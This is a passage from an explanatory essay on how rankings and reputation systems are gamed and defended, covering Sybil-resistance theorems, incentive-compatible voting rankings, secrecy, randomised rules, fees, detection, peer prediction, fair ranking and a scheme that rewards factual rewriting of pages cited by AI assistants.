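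More surprisingly, making clickbait take more effort can reduce quality. Creators still need clickbait to win, and the more effort it takes, the less they have left for quality. A creator won't put in more effort than the recommendation is worth, so the highest quality worth producing satisfies q + γ(q + 1) = 1, which gives q = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This falls from 0.82 when γ is 0.1 to 0.33 when γ is 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality viewers consume also falls as γ rises, provided that all viewers have the same tolerance.

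Viewers can be better off with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. If clickbait takes no effort to add, creators competing for engagement add it until viewers gain nothing. When the platform picks posts at random, creators have no reason to add clickbait or quality, and viewers in the example keep a benefit of 1. This result holds only if posts made without effort are worth seeing, and it can reverse when viewers differ in their tolerance for clickbait. It is therefore more a reason to be wary of engagement ranking than an argument for choosing posts at random.

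Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between clickbait and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top tweets in their ranked and chronological feeds. They used the anger readers saw in a tweet as a proxy for clickbait, and its number of likes as a proxy for quality. In the ranked feed, the correlation was 0.13 overall, but only 0.09 for political tweets and 0.05 for the rest. Part of the overall correlation probably arose because political tweets were both angrier and more popular.

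The theory is more persuasive than this test of it, which uses likes to measure quality. Likes are a poor measure because they are also a form of engagement. Anger itself may attract likes, which is the problem the model is meant to explain. The correlation for political tweets was higher in the chronological feed, at 0.14, so the survey doesn't show that ranking caused it.

A poor post in a feed may not be the result of gaming. In the model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), a platform funded by advertising deliberately recommends some posts that viewers would be better off not seeing, because exposure encourages creators to produce more. It would do this even if it knew exactly how good every post was.

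## What makes a ranking harder to game, and at what cost?

Defences against gaming usually burden honest parties or make the ranking less accurate. Where a ranking is built from links, votes or endorsements, some of these drawbacks are unavoidable, because some reasonable requirements contradict one another.

### Why symmetric scores can't resist Sybils

A *reputation function* scores each member of a network whose members endorse one another, as web pages do with links. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, not on who the members are. PageRank in its usual form is symmetric.

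Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybils, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score. A function resists Sybils if no member can use false identities to match or overtake someone who outranked them.

To see why, take any network in which Wendy outranks Victor. Victor builds a fake copy of the whole network, with one false identity for each member and the same links between them. The copy of Wendy must score the same as the real Wendy because their positions are identical. Victor controls the copy, so one of his identities now has the same score as Wendy. Copying a whole network would be a lot of work, but Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the impossibility holds even if each member may add only one false identity.

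The theorem doesn't apply to a ranker that starts from members it already trusts. Victor can copy those members too, but the ranking still starts from the originals. One such method treats trust as a flow through the network and scores each member by how much can reach them. Suppose the ranker sends 3 units of trust to Victor and 2 to Wendy, and Victor passes 2 of his on to Wendy. He scores 3 and she scores 4. Sybils can't raise his score, because any trust they receive comes out of his 3 units. But he can withdraw his endorsement of Wendy and have a false identity that receives no trust endorse her instead. Her score then falls to 2, and he outranks her.

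Another method, PathRank, scores each member by the strongest single chain of trust that reaches them. Loiseau lists it as safe against both tricks. A chain can't grow stronger as it gets longer, so if Wendy outranks Victor, her strongest chain doesn't run through him and he can't break it. For the same reason, false identities that he endorses can't outrank him.

This protection has several drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the trusted members, and newcomers unknown to anyone close to those members will rank low however good they are. PathRank also ignores every chain except the strongest, so a thousand moderately trusted recommendations count for no more than one. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, compare ranking functions by how well they resist spam and how much they distort the ranking of honest pages. They find that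 the well-studied functions do badly on at least one of these measures, but prove that a variant of PageRank, which combines scores from several trusted starting points, does well on both.

### When the voters are also the candidates

Voters who are themselves being ranked can game a ranking without any false identities. A law school that fills in a reputation survey, for instance, can mark down its rivals. Altman and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, ask whether a ranking can remove this temptation. They call a ranking *weakly incentive compatible* if no member can change their own expected position by changing their votes, where a tie counts as a random order among those who tie. They then consider four modest requirements:

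- *Minimal fairness*: if nobody votes, everyone ties.
- *Weak monotonicity*: if everyone who voted for A also voted for B, B ranks at least as high as A.
- *Weak positive response*: gaining a vote never makes a member fall relative to anyone else.
- *Weak union*: putting two unconnected groups together doesn't change the order within either.

Their first theorem covers rankings that are weakly incentive compatible, minimally fair and non-trivial (votes can affect the order). Such a ranking can satisfy any one of the other three requirements, but no more than one.

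The proof starts with the smallest network in which the ranking doesn't tie everyone. Removing any vote from it makes everyone tie, which puts the voter in the middle on average. Since voters can't change their own position, the voter must also be in the middle when the vote is there, with somebody above and somebody below. If the ranking satisfies both monotonicity and positive response, anyone who receives a vote must be at the top, because they would tie with everyone without that vote and can't fall by gaining it. The voter and the member at the bottom therefore received no votes. Monotonicity requires two members with no votes to tie, but the voter ranks above the bottom member, which is a contradiction.

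The second theorem is that no weakly incentive compatible, minimally fair and non-trivial ranking satisfies any of four stricter requirements. Strong monotonicity means B ranks strictly above A if B has all of A's voters and at least one more. Strong positive response means an extra vote breaks a tie. The strong union condition means a group's internal order stays the same even if its members vote for outsiders. Strong incentive compatibility means nobody can gain by changing their votes, however much they value each position.

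The proof for the first two of these uses only two websites. If neither links to the other, they tie, and each has an even chance of coming first. If one then links to the other, either requirement ranks the linked site strictly higher, so the linking site has lowered its own position.

The rankings that escape the first theorem are artificial. In one, the only vote that counts is a particular member's vote for one other member. That vote puts its recipient first and a third member last, with everyone else tied in between. The theorems don't show that members can gain much by manipulating ordinary rankings, though. In related work, Altman and Tennenholtz proved bounds on how far PageRank and other systems fall short of incentive compatibility.

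A ranker can also avoid both theorems by collecting votes from people who aren't in the ranking, such as shoppers, but it then has to check that they really are shoppers. Outside voters may still misreport their preferences to get an outcome they like. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) proves that ruling this out conflicts with a requirement to follow the majority's preferences.

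### Keeping the rule secret

Keeping a ranking rule secret can make it harder to game, because the people being ranked may waste effort on the wrong things. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely on secrecy, low stakes or extra information about malicious users, and compares this to cryptography before it had a formal theory.

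Secrecy can also make a ranking less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues study people who have to work out a hidden rule from examples. They define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when it is public, and give conditions under which it is positive.

The twenty applicants from the earlier examples show how this can happen. An applicant gains 1 by passing and loses 0.5 for each false point, and those at 70 or above are qualified. The table shows the number of wrong decisions when everyone guesses the bar correctly and when everyone is off by one point.

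| Actual bar | Applicants think it is one point lower | Applicants know it | Applicants think it is one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 72 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Hiding a ranking rule works badly when the ranker has already adjusted it for gaming. Secrecy helps a ranker who has left the bar at 70, because unqualified applicants misjudge how much to add to their scores. But if the ranker has raised the bar to 72 to allow for gaming, the applicants at 70 and 71 need to know they must reach 72. If they think the bar is 71, they stop there and fail.

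The people who best guess how a secret ranking works are not necessarily the best qualified to rank highly. A large shop can pay consultants to study a search engine, and the romance authors who gamed Amazon's recommendations had private chat groups. Secrecy makes gaming hardest for people without such help, and it also hinders the honest newcomers among them, who only want to know what to put on their page.

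### Adding randomness

A sharp cutoff makes one extra point very valuable to anyone just below it. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg analyse rules that instead accept some applicants by lottery, with a chance that rises gradually with their score.

Suppose that an applicant with a score of 69 or less never passes, one with 70 passes 40% of the time, one with 71 passes 80% of the time, and anyone higher always passes. An extra point raises the chance of passing by at most 40 percentage points, which is worth 0.4. Gaining that point costs 0.5, so nobody has a reason to game the score.

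| Rule | Expected wrong decisions | Cost of gaming to the qualified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at 70 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bar at 71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bar at 72 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lottery | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

If a wrong decision counts as much as one unit of effort, the lottery is the best of these rules. Applicants at 70 and 71 also do better on average under the lottery than under a bar of 72, which they can reach only by spending effort on false points. Braverman and Garg prove that the most efficient rule, measured by accuracy minus the effort qualified applicants spend, has to involve some randomness. In many natural cases, nobody games that rule.

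Such a rule is hard to keep to. Once the lottery has stopped the gaming, the ranker can trust the scores and would make fewer mistakes by accepting everyone at 70 or above, but doing so would make gaming worthwhile again. The lottery also has to turn away some qualified people by chance, which would be hard to defend to a rejected applicant whose equally qualified friend got in.

Braverman and Garg suggest making the measure itself noisier, because a ranker can't choose to ignore that kind of randomness. In some cases this makes decisions both more accurate and fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can game it. Randomness in search rankings can also encourage authors to cover different topics, as in Tennenholtz and Kurland's game between publishers.

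### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

A ranker normally gives each signal the weight that best predicts quality in past data. Frankel and Kartik argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the weight should be smaller, because a larger weight makes gaming more rewarding, and gaming makes the signal less informative.

In a simple version of their model, a person's score is x = q + wg. Here q is their quality, g is their ability to game, and w is the weight the ranker gives the score. The ranker estimates quality as wx. If q and g are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared error is

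(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the cost of paying too little attention to quality, and the second is the damage from gaming.

| Weight | How the ranker arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumes that nobody games | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Retrains on new data until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Minimises the error, allowing for gaming | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |

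Most of the benefit here comes from recognizing that people game the ranking at all, and underweighting the signal reduces the remaining error by about 9%. At a weight of 0.59, people game less, and the resulting data make a weight of 0.74 look best. The ranker again has to keep the lower weight, because gaming would increase at 0.74.

Real rankers combine many signals, and resistance to faking is only one criterion for weighting them. Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg discuss three criteria in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023): how well a behaviour reflects what users value, how hard it is for producers to manipulate, and how accurately the platform can predict it. In their model, users benefit when the platform gives more weight to behaviours that reflect value and are easy to predict, while producers benefit from more weight on those that reflect value and are hard to manipulate.

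The 30 points that Facebook gave to a significant comment look poorly chosen by these standards, since a publisher could get comments by starting an argument. A survey asking whether a post was worth seeing would probably reflect value better, but few people answer surveys, so a platform would have to guess most of the answers. Discounting a signal also discards information from honest users. If a shop stops trusting five-star reviews, a good new product that has only those reviews in its favour will take longer to rise in the ranking.

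### Making fakes more expensive

Fake accounts (Sybils) stop being worthwhile when each one costs more than it earns. A campaign that needs 10,000 Meta accounts would pay $800 for phone verification, at the average price of eight cents each. A one-time joining fee of $1 would add $10,000 to the campaign's costs, while an honest user would pay only $1.

Fees also discourage *whitewashing*, in which somebody with a bad reputation starts again under a new name. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats it as one of the main threats to reputation systems, along with dishonest feedback and Sybils. In Loiseau's example, each side gains 1 from an honest trade, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gains 2, so cheating brings an extra 1 now. If people value the next round at 90% of the current one, a cheat whom nobody trusts again loses future trades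 worth 9, which outweighs the gain. If new identities are free, the cheat can avoid that loss by taking a new name. A fee of f for the new name, paid in the next round, is equivalent to 0.9f now, so any fee above about 1.11 removes the gain from cheating.

Honest newcomers also pay the fee, and a fee high enough to deter a business might keep out a poor user. Identity checks can similarly exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also require a central body that everyone relies on. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without such a body, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

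Purchase checks like Expedia's seem to reduce fake reviews, but they also exclude some honest ones. A guest who booked directly with a hotel can't warn Expedia's users about a bad stay.

### Detection and penalties

Detection lets a ranker leave entry free and act only against suspicious accounts, but honest accounts can look suspicious too. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 honest ones, so suspending them all would hurt more honest users than cheats. If 10% of the accounts were fake, the same detector would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 9,000 honest ones.

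Better evidence can improve these odds. Engineers at Tuenti, a Spanish social network, tried a detector that starts from accounts known to be real and follows friendships outward, assuming that Sybils have few friendships with real users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected because users had reported them. Like other methods that rely on trusted starting points, the detector can penalize newcomers, because a genuine user with few friends can resemble a Sybil. The 90% figure covers only the most suspicious accounts, so it gives little indication of how many fakes the detector missed.

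Large penalties can deter gaming even when a ranker rarely catches it, as American fines for fake reviews could. But larger penalties also do more harm to the falsely accused and give rivals more to gain from planting evidence, such as bad links after Google's Penguin update. Human review before a severe penalty reduces mistakes but is slow and expensive.

### Removing the profit

A platform that controls payments can remove the motive for gaming instead of looking for the people who do it. For example, a music service could cap the number of plays per listener that earn royalties, though this would also reduce what an artist earns from a devoted fan.

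Payments can also encourage honest reviews, but simply rewarding reviewers for agreeing with one another would not. In an example from Loiseau, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so a reward for agreement would encourage her to lie.

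*Peer prediction* pays her according to how well her report predicts another buyer's. The shop calculates what a person with her reported experience should expect, and her score is the logarithm of the probability this gives to the other buyer's actual report. If she honestly reports a bad experience, her average score is −0.69. If she falsely reports a good one, the shop assumes that she expects another good report with a probability of 71%, and her average score falls to −0.76. Honesty is therefore her best choice, provided that the other buyers are honest. (The shop can add a constant so that the payments are positive.)

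Reviewers can also agree to report a good experience every time, in which case each scores −0.34, better than honest reviewers do. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, which seems reasonable among strangers. But one person who controls many accounts, known as Sybils, can coordinate them easily, so the method needs some protection against them. It also can't offer reviewers more than a seller who refunds a $25 product.

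### Changing the formula

When a formula changes often, whatever people built to game it stops working sooner. A link farm that costs $1,000 and earns $200 a month must work for more than five months to make a profit. A search engine that discounted the links from such farms every four months would make them unprofitable.

However, Google's updates affected review spam only briefly, which is discouraging. Changing a formula also helps little if the new one has a weak point that is just as easy to exploit.

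Formula changes hurt honest parties too. A business may lose much of its traffic overnight without changing anything, and when Times Higher Education changes its measures for 2028, universities will find it hard to tell whether they have improved. But real quality should be more likely than a trick to keep being rewarded after a change, since any reasonable formula is meant to reward quality. Frequent changes may therefore encourage improvement if the formulas are all meant to measure the same quality, but discourage it if that quality keeps changing too.

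### When a fix opens a new route

A ranker might try to reduce the rewards of first place by sharing visibility more evenly. Many researchers also recommend this for fairness, because small differences in estimated relevance can lead to large differences in attention. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking* that some rules for sharing visibility reward duplicate listings.

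Suppose that ten sellers each list one similar lamp, and the shop gives every listing an equal share of attention.

| | Seller with duplicates | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| One listing each | 10% | 10% |
| One seller lists the lamp five times | 36% | 7% |
| The shop merges the duplicates | 10% | 10% |

Merging duplicates restores the shares, but only if the shop recognises the duplicates. To avoid detection, the seller can photograph the lamp from another angle, change its name or open several accounts. If the shop divides attention between sellers instead of listings, sellers have a reason to create extra accounts, known as Sybils. A strict filter may also merge two different lamps that look alike.

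Test-optional college admissions can go wrong in a similar way. To be fair to applicants who can't take the test, a college stops requiring scores, and applicants who did badly then leave theirs out. If the college treats a missing score as average, applicants who scored below average gain by hiding their scores, but if it treats a missing score as a bad sign, it penalises the applicants it wanted to help.

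Patro and colleagues recommend using simulations and models to study how ranked parties will respond over time, rather than giving up on fairness. They warn that the results depend on the assumptions used. They also note that outside researchers seldom have the data they need, because standard datasets contain little information about fake reviews or other manipulation.

### Rewarding facts in AI answers

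The defences discussed so far mostly reduce the gains from gaming. Xu, Guo and Xiong proposed in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (August 2026) that AI assistants should also reward website owners for useful rewriting. They argue that if a platform only punishes suspicious pages, owners have no profitable way to improve.

Their scheme compares each page with its previous version. A language model counts the factual claims that the new version makes more prominent and that the old version supports. A page about earbuds earns credit for stating their battery life, sweat resistance and weight more clearly, but not for adding that experts recommend them. The platform also looks for patterns in how owners have been rewriting pages to win citations, and gives each page a suspicion score. It then computes

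final suspicion = suspicion score − credit

An owner can earn only a limited amount of credit by listing facts. Suspicious pages stay in the material the assistant reads, but they come after less suspicious ones, and the assistant gets a warning about the suspicious patterns.

Xu and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation. A language model rewrote pages over five rounds, and three assistants answered questions from three datasets. The table shows one assistant's results on the shopping questions.

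| Defence | Visibility removed from rewritten pages | Visibility compared with before any rewriting | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the assistant | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| Rewarding supported facts | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 |

Owners of suspicious pages lost about half of their original visibility when those pages were removed. With another assistant and research questions, they lost 86%.

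The new scheme had the highest combined score in all nine comparisons, but that score is a poor measure of success. If rewriting raises a page's visibility from 100 to 120, a defence that restores it to exactly 100 removes 16.7% of the raised visibility and leaves the owner where they started, for a combined score of 16.7. Doing nothing removes 0% and leaves the owner 20% above the start, for a higher score of 20. The score also depends on how much the rewriting would have gained without a defence. The table's figures imply that this gain was about 19% for the pages rewritten under the new scheme and about 1% for those rewritten under the warning.

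Direct ratings of quality are better evidence. A language model rated the pages written under the new scheme 0.760 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 for the other defences. The assistant's answers scored 0.520, compared with 0.506 to 0.515. The improvements are small, and no human readers confirmed them.

When the researchers told the simulated owners exactly how the scheme worked, its combined score fell but stayed well above the warning's. This is encouraging, because a real rule would probably leak. When they removed the suspicion penalty, owners collected the reward while continuing to manipulate, and the combined score turned negative. Checking claims against an outside page also failed, because the attacker could create a page to support them.

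Checking against the owner's earlier version avoids that trick, but it doesn't show that a claim is true. A seller who put a false battery life in the first version could get credit for displaying it more prominently in the second. Owners get no credit for adding new facts, even carefully researched ones, and a new page has no earlier version to compare against. The scheme may therefore work best for established pages with reliable but badly presented information.

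### How open should a ranking be?

Publishing a formula lets outsiders check how a ranker applies it. Thaddeus could test Columbia's figures because U.S. News said what it counted. A university can't challenge a mistake in its score without knowing how the ranker calculated the score. Openness also gives small businesses some of the knowledge that large ones buy from consultants. If a ranker wants people to improve, it has to tell them what improvement it will reward.

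A secret formula makes it easier for a platform to favour its own interests undetected. Patro and colleagues mention platforms that rank products while selling rival ones, and say that such a platform may be able to favour its own products in ways that nobody else can detect.

But a published formula also lets everyone see which feature is easiest to fake. Northeastern University, for example, knew exactly how small its classes had to be to improve its U.S. News ranking. Detection depends even more on secrecy. ICML's test for reviewers who used language models would have been useless if the organisers had published the hidden phrases in advance.

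The harm from publishing how a ranker works depends on what it measures. Publishing a measure does little harm, and may do good, if the only practical way to raise it is to improve what is being ranked. But when likes cost a fraction of a cent each, publishing the exact weight they are given mainly helps people who buy them.

A ranker can publish what it rewards and keep its detection methods private. Those it ranks then know what to work on, while cheats have to guess what will get them caught. This secrecy hurts honest parties who are wrongly flagged, because they can't see the evidence against them. Explaining each flag would help them appeal, but it would also help cheats learn to avoid detection. An independent auditor could examine the detector in confidence and measure how often it is wrong, but those flagged would have to trust the auditor because they couldn't check for themselves.
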